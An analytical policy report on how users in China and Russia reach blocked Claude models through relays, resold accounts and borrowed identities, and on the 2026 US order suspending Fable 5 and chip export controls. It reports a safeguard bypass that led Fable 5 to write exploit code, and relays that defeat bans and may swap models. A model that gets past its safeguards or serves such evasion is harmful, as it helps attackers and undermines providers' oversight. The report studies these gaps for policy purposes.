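Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, wrote two studies for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. *How to Use Banned US Models in China* (2025) is based on product listings and customer reviews on China's largest shopping site. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) is based on developers' public discussions, other desk research and informal conversations. Qian doesn't say how many listings she read or how many people she spoke to, so her work can show that a practice exists but not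 how common it is.

The buyers she found in 2025 were mostly ordinary. Many reviews of Claude listings came from computing students, some of whom said Claude had helped them pass courses. The most popular Claude seller had made more than 50,000 sales, about 7,000 of them to returning customers. Many sellers had made their living topping up game accounts or unlocking foreign subscriptions before adding AI to their range.

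WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (June 2026) draws on conversations with academics and with engineers at several Chinese technology companies, who said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Chongluadao (2026), a Vietnamese anti-fraud organisation, adds that its investigator Ngo Minh Hieu and other researchers showed WIRED channels where people sell accounts. WIRED also interviewed Qian, so its report is not fully independent of hers. Both reports mainly cover people who had managed to get access. Someone who gave up after a ban is much less likely to review a seller or talk to a reporter about Claude.

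### What happened after each restriction

OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024. The Chinese government had already blocked ChatGPT, but developers had been building products on the API. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* described the block as an opportunity for Chinese companies such as Baidu, SenseTime and Zhipu to win over those developers. But in 2025, Qian found that Microsoft still supplied OpenAI's models to Chinese business customers from data centres outside China, while resellers served individuals.

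Anthropic allowed Chinese companies to use Claude through subsidiaries in supported countries until it introduced its majority-ownership rule in September 2025. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports allegations that companies including Ant Financial and ByteDance still got access through foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and individual accounts. If the allegations are true, the rule made their use a breach of Anthropic's terms but did not end it. Anthropic responded that it was improving detection and closing accounts.

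In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for an official identity document and a live photograph of their face. Osawa wrote at the time, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, that Anthropic had "quietly flourished" in China because businesses, including large technology companies, got around its restrictions. Only certain uses or signs of abuse triggered the new check, and Qian says she could still use Claude from mainland China without being asked to complete it.

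*Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude's account bans, reports that sellers responded to the identity checks by offering accounts that they claimed had already passed. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relayed a report that the market had grown rapidly. Neither source measures how many buyers the checks turned away.

Enforcement looked erratic to users. 袁 describes a paying customer whose replacement account lasted one minute. Anthropic then restored the old account, which worked normally with the same connection and payment card. Another user made no attempt to hide being in China and had three working accounts. A third took precautions for over a year, then lost the account because Anthropic's system judged the user to be under 18. Users' theories about what triggers a ban are therefore poor evidence of how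 Anthropic detects these users.

袁, citing Anthropic's transparency report, writes that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won about 42,000 (10.6 per cent). These figures cover all reasons for a ban and don't separate China from other countries.

The available revenue estimate does not show how much Anthropic earned from sales to China. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) calculates this as $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. The estimate includes violations unrelated to location and leaves out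 customers whom Anthropic had not identified, so sales to China could be well below it or, in principle, above it.

A stricter policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and the biggest reported disruption was in Russia, another country Anthropic does not serve. Ivan Kopylov of the Russian company MWS AI estimated that about nine in ten active accounts in Russia had faced some restriction, and that fewer than 5 per cent of users asked to prove their identity had succeeded. His figure for restricted accounts includes people whom Anthropic had only asked for identification, although the headline of CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) says that up to 90 per cent lost access. He based his estimate on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying users.

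Even if the true share is much lower, identity checks seem to have disrupted Russian users far more than location checks had. Some of the demand may move to open Chinese models. Kopylov said that more than half of the companies his firm deals with planned to use them more within three months.

### A trade split among separate businesses

Qian describes a trade with several layers. Account suppliers open or acquire accounts in bulk, and may buy phone numbers, payment cards or identities from other specialists. Relay services use those accounts to forward customers' requests. Resellers buy access from the relays and resell it to individuals. Most businesses do only one or two of these jobs, and many never deal directly with the others.

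Removing one business therefore leaves the rest in place. If Anthropic bans a relay's accounts, the relay can buy more. If the relay closes, its customers and resellers can move to another. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours but gives no measurements.

The same division of labour could also be a weakness. If most relays depend on a handful of account suppliers, stopping those suppliers would disrupt many relays at once, but stopping a handful would make little difference if there are hundreds. Qian's research does not establish which is the case.

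The Chinese authorities are best placed to act against sellers in China, but they have little reason to enforce a US company's terms. Most relays also break Chinese law, which requires AI services to register and undergo a security assessment. Qian finds that small operators usually escape punishment and that larger ones run a greater risk. By the time of her 2025 study, the government had explicitly banned only one US model, ChatGPT, and the shopping site policed ChatGPT listings much more strictly than Claude listings.

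### Why resold access can cost less than the official price

Qian found API tokens offered at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Her 2025 study shows that the price depends on what the customer gets, so these offers don't necessarily contradict the argument that blocking makes access more expensive.

| Offer | Resale price | Official price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of Claude Pro on an official account | 199 yuan (about $27) | $20 | 35 per cent more |
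| One month of Claude Pro through a third-party website | 65 yuan (about $9) | $20 | 55 per cent less |
| API tokens officially worth $1 | 1 yuan (about $0.14) | $1 | 86 per cent less |

An official account cost more than in a supported country, as expected if blocking raises costs. With the cheaper offers, customers reach the model through a stranger and cannot easily tell which model they are using.

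Shared subscriptions explain how a relay could charge so little and still make money. A subscription has a flat monthly price, but a heavy user can get far more tokens from it than the same money would buy through the API. Suppose a $200 subscription provides tokens that would cost $2,000 through the API. If a relay shares it among enough customers to use all the tokens, each dollar's worth at API prices costs the relay 10 cents. If Anthropic bans the account after ten days of a 30-day month and gives no refund, the relay has sold only a third of the tokens, and each dollar's worth has cost it 30 cents. It can still undercut the official price by almost 70 per cent.

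Bans could therefore be raising costs even when the resale price is below the official one. To measure the effect of bans, researchers would have to compare resale prices before and after a wave of them, for the same model and quality of service.

The evidence for sharing comes from public discussions among developers, who also mention free trial credit, unused allowances and discounts for students or companies. Anthropic has confirmed in its reports that people exploited education and start-up accounts. But Qian did not have any relay's financial records, so it is unknown how much each method contributes to the relays' discounts.

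Relay services can get accounts almost free through fraud, because somebody else pays for them. Anthropic says that relay services have used stolen cards and credentials, but Qian considers it difficult to verify how much of the trade relies on fraud.

The best independent evidence is for resellers substituting a cheaper model, and it comes from the CISPA audit. Qian overstates the audit's findings when she cites it as showing widespread substitution across 17 services, because the researchers tested only three in depth.

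Customers may also pay for more tokens than they would need on an official account. Providers charge much less for material they have recently processed and stored temporarily in a cache. A relay that keeps moving a customer between accounts loses this discount, so the customer pays the full rate for the same material again. If the price per token is 86 per cent lower but the customer pays for three times as many tokens, the real saving is 58 per cent.

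The sale of user logs is still mostly conjecture. A relay can store every question and answer it handles, including a programmer's code and Claude's attempts to improve it. These logs could be valuable for training another model. Several Chinese developers have claimed that relays make their real profit by selling them and use cheap tokens to attract customers. Qian says nobody has verified that relays systematically sell their logs. She found public datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source, but they might not have come from relays.

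Anthropic's later accusation that SenseTime bought conversation records from data vendors makes such a trade more plausible, but it doesn't show that income from logs pays for the discounts. Showing that would require at least a price for the logs and an estimate of how much of the traffic buyers want.

Both of Qian's studies report a discount of 70 to 90 per cent, although Anthropic introduced the ownership rule and identity checks between them. The second study may not have measured prices again, since it repeats the earlier figure and the same example of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens. If it did, the unchanged discount suggests that the new controls had little effect on resale prices.

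### Exposed data and borrowed identities

Relay customers usually cannot identify who runs the relay, yet their business plans, private messages and company source code can end up on its server. Some Chinese developers warn that people with access to the server's logs could use them for fraud or blackmail, and others have built private relays to avoid the risk. Qian reports these warnings but no confirmed case of blackmail.

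The trade in identities affects people who may never use AI. Drawing on informal conversations and desk research, Qian writes that agents go to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete identity checks in person. She also points to an earlier black market around Worldcoin, which issued digital identities in return for iris scans. Dealers collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each.

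In November 2026, CNews described a similar trade for Russian customers. Middlemen looked for people on building sites and in factories who would provide documents for a fee. They recruited citizens of Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. CNews does not identify its source, but the account fits Qian's description of another market.

Someone who keeps the passport copy and face recording used to open an AI account could also use them to open a bank account or invent an employment record, and the police may question the passport's owner first. Qian describes these uses as possible but documents no victims from the Claude trade. An identity check meant to make users traceable can lead investigators to a building worker who was paid once and knows nothing about the requests sent from the account.

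Identity checks can also penalize people for their nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collects complaints from users who lost their accounts after presenting Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that some users with Chinese passports lost access after passing the check, while others kept it. Anthropic's policy concerns where people are and who controls their company, and a passport does not establish either. But users chose to post these complaints, which do not show how many of them were living in a supported country.

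### From hobbyists to dangerous users

Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly get help with a biological weapon, without being traced, by using the same methods as a blocked programmer. The part about access is well supported, because relays sell to strangers, including customers outside China. Vedomosti reports an estimate that Russians spend 100 million to 150 million roubles a month on foreign AI models through Chinese relays. Relays have little means of recognising a terrorist among these customers.

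A relay also makes bans much less effective. Even when a monitor detects a harmful request, the provider can ban only the relay's account, and the relay can send the same person's next request through another account.

Qian goes further, saying that the relay, not the provider, controls inference for these users, but this is true only if the relay substitutes a model it runs itself. To get an answer from Claude, the relay must still send the request to Anthropic or a cloud company that offers Claude, where safety filters can block it. A relay mainly defeats controls based on who is asking, which matter most for questions that are acceptable from a microbiologist but dangerous from someone else.

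Hobbyists find relays convenient, but that also doesn't prove that dangerous people prefer them. A student can tolerate an operator who reads every message and may sell it, but someone planning an attack has much more to fear from that operator and from the payment record. Such a person might choose an open-weight model on a private machine or an ordinary account in a supported country. If the relay secretly supplies a weaker model, the answers may also be wrong in ways a non-expert would not notice.

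*The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* that restrictions can miss determined actors and still hurt legitimate developers. Research on the resale market supports the point about legitimate developers better than the point about determined actors, because the customers it observed were students and programmers. Anthropic's investigations show that some fraudsters also use relays, but its published cases do not show how many of a relay's customers are dangerous.

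Anthropic could test whether relays attract dangerous users by having reviewers judge random samples of requests from accounts it has linked to relays and from ordinary accounts, without knowing which were which. A higher rate of serious misuse among the relay requests would suggest that they do, while equal rates would suggest that relays mostly hide the same mix of people that Anthropic serves elsewhere.

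## The June 2026 order to exclude foreign nationals

Anthropic's own rules depend on where its users are and who controls their companies. In June 2026, the US government ordered it to keep two new models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and is the nearest thing to a natural experiment in controlling AI by nationality. But because Anthropic shut out everyone, the episode doesn't show how often a nationality check would wrongly admit or block people.

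### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it.

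Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreigners access without a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the department gave the company 90 minutes.

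On 26 June, Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

### Why Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners

The letter required a licence to send the models to any destination abroad, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. In US export law, that term excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents, so the need for a licence depended on location, nationality and residence status. If answering a request counts as an export, the letter's wording also covered Americans abroad, although Anthropic described the order as applying to foreign nationals.

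| User | Where the connection comes from | Licence needed on the letter's wording |
|---|---|---|
| American in Texas | United States | No |
| Indian citizen with permanent residence in Texas | United States | No |
| Indian citizen on a temporary work visa in Texas | United States | Yes |
| American in Berlin | Germany | Yes |
| Briton in London | United Kingdom | Yes |

Geoblocking could have blocked most users like the last two. But the three people in Texas might work in the same office and share a network address, and nothing in their requests shows their immigration status. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

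Documents could have distinguished permanent residents from temporary visa holders, but only if Anthropic had asked for the right ones, because an Indian passport looks the same whichever status its holder has. Anthropic had been asking some users for identity documents since April, so it could have blocked everyone and readmitted those who proved they qualified. Even without errors, checking 100 million users at a million a day, a hypothetical and generous rate, would have taken more than three months.

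Nationality is even harder to check for business customers, because an account often belongs to a company rather than a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that requests also come from internal tools, automated agents and products that pass their users' text to the model. Anthropic may know that the customer is a US company without knowing which employee typed the question. To block only foreign nationals, it would have had to rely on thousands of customers to check their own staff.

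Anthropic could have excluded its own foreign employees, since an employer can find out its employees' immigration status. But Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

According to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), the letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. It gave no explanation of what had prompted the order. Anthropic later confirmed that researchers at Amazon, an investor in the company, had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

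Giving the government's side, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused, according to Rozenshtein's summary. Sacks compared what the bypass made possible to a working cyber weapon. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review across government departments and said the law did not require one.

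Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It tested other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that several less capable ones could find the same flaws and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not prevent attackers from doing those particular tasks with another model. An outside security researcher who reviewed the findings, quoted by the R Street Institute, also considered them ordinary defensive work. The tests do not show whether someone could have developed the bypass to expose more of the model's abilities. Anthropic says the reported technique did not expose any that were unique to Mythos.

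Even on the government's account, nationality was a poor guide to the danger. A bypass works equally well for an American criminal, who could have kept using the model under the order if Anthropic had been able to block only foreign nationals. Export law covers access by foreigners, so an order issued under it had to define the risk by nationality.

It is doubtful that giving foreign nationals access to a model through a chatbot counts as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users see only an answer, never the weights or source code. It compares this with giving someone a compiled program. Under the export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The government's best reply may be that foreign users could distill the model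 from its answers. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

Before the government lifted the order a week later, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for harmful requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but that figure is weak evidence of how well it blocks techniques nobody has reported yet. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

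Anthropic also made promises to the government, including early access to important new models and prompt reports of serious bypasses. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Lutnick cited such commitments in his letter of 30 June and reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Neither the classifier nor the promises concerned nationality. Fable 5 returned to users around the world, and Anthropic still could not tell which of them were foreign.

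### What the shutdown achieved and what it cost

Anthropic took at most about seven hours to shut down Fable and Mythos. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m. on 13 June. It was also as complete as a block can be, because relay services, stolen accounts and borrowed passports are useless when the provider has stopped running the model. Moonshot could not have shut down Kimi K2.7 in the same way, because it had published the model.

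Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 only because it had not released the model's weights. It could also cut off access through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The shutdown could not take back the answers customers had received in the first three days, and they could still use other models. There is no public evidence that the shutdown stopped an attack.

The order's burden fell on lawful users. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and companies that had built it into their products had to switch to another model at once. In an open letter quoted by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, security professionals complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Defenders could still use Claude Opus 4.8, so they lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over it. Measuring that advantage would require comparing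 what defenders found with each model, and those who complained did not provide such a comparison.

Allied countries lost access on the same terms as hostile ones. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities. CEPA, a US think tank on transatlantic affairs, notes that Britain was cut off even though it had reviewed Fable 5 before release. The episode also led to calls abroad for less dependence on American technology. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Even if the motive was not to target Europe, a hospital in Berlin that relies on a US model can still lose it overnight.

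### Admitting only vetted users

A provider that cannot identify everyone it must exclude can instead list the people it will admit. The US government and the companies did this in several ways in 2026.

| Programme | Who could get in | Who decided | Treatment of foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies | Commerce Department | Foreign employees of listed organisations admitted; foreign partners left waiting |
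| GPT-5.6 preview, from 26 June | About 20 companies | OpenAI, with government approval | No nationality test in the published rules; connections from unsupported countries may fail |
| Fewer cyber refusals on GPT-6 Astra, as of late November | Approved businesses and some of their users | OpenAI | No nationality test in the published rules |

Lutnick attached to his letter a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5, and said he could change it "at any time". Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so listed organisations did not have to tell foreign employees from American ones. An Indian engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5,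 while an American freelancer could not. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to readmit its international partners.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June under a similar arrangement. The White House had asked it to limit the release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Under the rules in OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, the company invited organisations that already had an account representative and told the government who was taking part. Individuals could not join, and there was no application form or waiting list. Even a foreign company that met every reasonable security standard therefore had no way to apply.

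OpenAI complied but objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners" (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the restriction voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, which must have made the request hard to refuse. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit their models if they did not cooperate.

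GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, has a narrower restriction. Ordinary customers can use the model, but it refuses many requests about hacking. Security teams can apply through a programme called Daybreak for a version that refuses fewer. Under OpenAI's rules at the end of November 2026, the company considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. To get fewer refusals from Astra, a user must belong to an organisation approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which is open only to businesses. Members may not resell access or forward other people's requests.

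Governments can also apply, and the rules do not require applicants to be American. Nationality could still affect how OpenAI assesses risk, and a rejected applicant would struggle to find out whether it had. OpenAI's support staff cannot explain a failed verification, and in August applicants could neither try again nor appeal. Foreign applicants may have the most trouble if reviewers do not recognize their documents or employers, but OpenAI does not publish approval rates by country.

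A provider that vets an organisation must also trust its staff. If each of 100 organisations gave 200 employees access, 20,000 people would have it, and the provider would depend on the organisations to supervise them. The provider can also make mistakes in its own vetting. OpenAI said it had corrected a technical error in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. It did not say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to someone who should have been refused.

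In the known leak from a programme of this kind, a small group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had restricted this earlier model to selected partners. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. The leak did not come through a vetted customer. One of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that person's access helped the others. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group had not used the model for attacks but still had access to it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems.

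Stricter checks on the partners would not have kept this group out, because they got in through a supplier. But they could only use the model and had no copy of its weights, unlike in the LLaMA leak, so Anthropic could still cut them off once it found them.

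## Trade and enforcement records on chips and rented computing power

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the enforcement record is longer for chips than for models. That record is mainly trade statistics, court cases and decisions about individual companies. These show that chips have reached China illegally, but not how many. They contain very little about Chinese companies that legally used American chips in other countries.

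### Estimates of diversion

Trade statistics record the destination and value of goods, but not who ends up using them. Sales figures can mislead even about the destination. In its 2025 financial year, NVIDIA attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, although less than 2 per cent came from chips it shipped there. High imports do not prove diversion either, since data centres in Malaysia, for example, serve American cloud companies and local businesses as well as Chinese customers.

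The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of large deals, so they may count too many chips or too few. Two reports may describe the same shipment but name different middlemen, and some shipments go undetected. The median is an informed guess, since the top of the range is dozens of times the bottom.

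The danger also depends on where the chips ended up. If 140,000 modern chips were in one place and properly connected, they could train a very large model. If they were spread among thousands of buyers in eight-chip servers, they could run and adapt existing models but could not train a new one together.

### Guilty pleas and allegations

Court cases provide firmer evidence, but of far fewer chips. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4 per cent of the median estimate for 2024. The department also announced charges against other people, which were still only allegations.

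Other countries may prosecute similar conduct under different laws. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Lying to a supplier can be a crime in itself, so prosecutors did not need to prove a US export offence.

Conviction counts, like counts of banned accounts, show the minimum number of violations but not whether violations are rising or falling. Convictions also overrepresent people within reach of the authorities, who can imprison an exporter in Texas but usually can't arrest the buyer in China.

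### The Megaspeed investigation

The largest publicly known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company founded in 2023. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites a Bloomberg figure of at least $4.6 billion for the NVIDIA hardware that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported by November 2025. At a hypothetical $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 chips, nearly as many as the median estimate for a whole year's smuggling. But the $4.6 billion is the value of all the imports, not just the hardware Megaspeed allegedly sent on to China.

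Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises the official timeline of the US investigation into Megaspeed, which began in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation. In November 2026, the two departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

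On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. To list a company, BIS needs reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. That is far below the standard for a criminal conviction, so the listing does not prove that Megaspeed diverted chips.

One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Apex lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as security. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. The loan links Alibaba to Megaspeed financially, but it does not show that any chip went to China. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted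 chips and said it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before BIS listed it, but NVIDIA's decision did not bind other suppliers. Before listing Megaspeed, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that the government had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. A company's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the authorities have no concerns about it.

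Experts also disagree about what the listing changed. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, concluded that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get NVIDIA's AI processors. The Entity List restricts only items that fall under US export rules, and most NVIDIA chips are made in Taiwan. BIS can extend a listing to more foreign-made goods with a designation called Footnote 4, but it did not do so here.

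Tom's Hardware disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Megaspeed would have needed a licence for them in Southeast Asia anyway, but BIS will now apply a presumption of refusal. This reading seems stronger, and it means the missing designation matters mainly for less powerful foreign-made chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company does not have to smuggle chips if it can rent them legally in another country. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 NVIDIA Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A server maker had sold the servers containing the chips to an Indonesian telecommunications company, which would provide the computing power to INF Tech. The chips stayed in Indonesia, and as the rules were then generally understood, nobody needed a licence.

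Location checks would not have caught this. An identity check would only have shown that the customer was Chinese, and the data centre was free to serve that customer.

*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, a legal analysis in the National Law Review (2026), links such arrangements to the growth in chip imports to Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. According to the analysis, some of those chips probably went on to China, but a company would have little reason to risk smuggling them when it could sell their computing power to China in apparent compliance with the law.

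Rental is probably a larger gap in the controls than smuggling, because a company that rents out chips can sign contracts openly, borrow against the chips and keep them under the manufacturer's warranty, none of which is easy for a smuggler. But nobody has published a reliable total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so this comparison is based on incentives and a few reported deals.

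### The rule of November 2026

BIS tried to close this gap with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Because the rule is interim, BIS can still revise it after public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies. BIS will decide applications case by case.

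A company is covered if it, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered, but no licence is required merely because a French company employs a Chinese engineer.

Companies can move their headquarters or split off a subsidiary, so BIS also expects data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in those places. Holland & Knight read this as widening the definition of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. Anthropic's similar rule sets a threshold of more than 50 per cent ownership. If control counts, the BIS checks could also catch a company whose Chinese investor has a minority stake but decisive voting rights.

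The threshold is a combined 12 million total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules, across the chips that covered companies can use. It applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that digital links count, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by putting half the machines in another building. The usual allowance for foreign-made goods with a small share of US content does not apply.

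Suppliers must get information about how the data centre checks its own customers and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), even when no licence is needed, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

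Whoever owns or operates the chips must get that later licence, even if they had no part in importing them. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to covered companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule neither defines "significant" nor identifies which prohibition the licence would exempt them from. By "significant", BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

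The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

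The United Arab Emirates is not among the five. Holland & Knight describe a separate licence requirement for it, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores earlier licence requirements for certain country groups, and the UAE was already in one of them. The exemption for US-headquartered recipients may therefore not work the same way there.

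The rule can also apply when the data centre's customer is not a covered company. BIS says it extends to customers that train models for covered companies, take part in training such models or provide models to covered companies. Jones Day and WilmerHale describe the provision in similar terms. Read broadly, it would cover a Singapore company that rents chips to build a translation model and sells the model to a Chinese retailer, so the data centre would also have to know who its customer's customers are.

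Two kinds of use remain outside the licence requirement. One is computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos to show people, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. A data centre normally cannot inspect what a customer runs, so it may have little more than the customer's word that a rented cluster is used for nothing else. The other is computing power rented inside the United States, because chips in an American data centre have not been exported. This rule would not stop a covered company turned away in Malaysia from renting the same chips in Virginia.

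### What fits below 12 million TPP

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Using the National Law Review's figure of 15,832, 757 H100s are below the limit of 12 million and 758 exceed it.

| NVIDIA chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
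|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were B200s, they would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. The arrangement would now need a licence.

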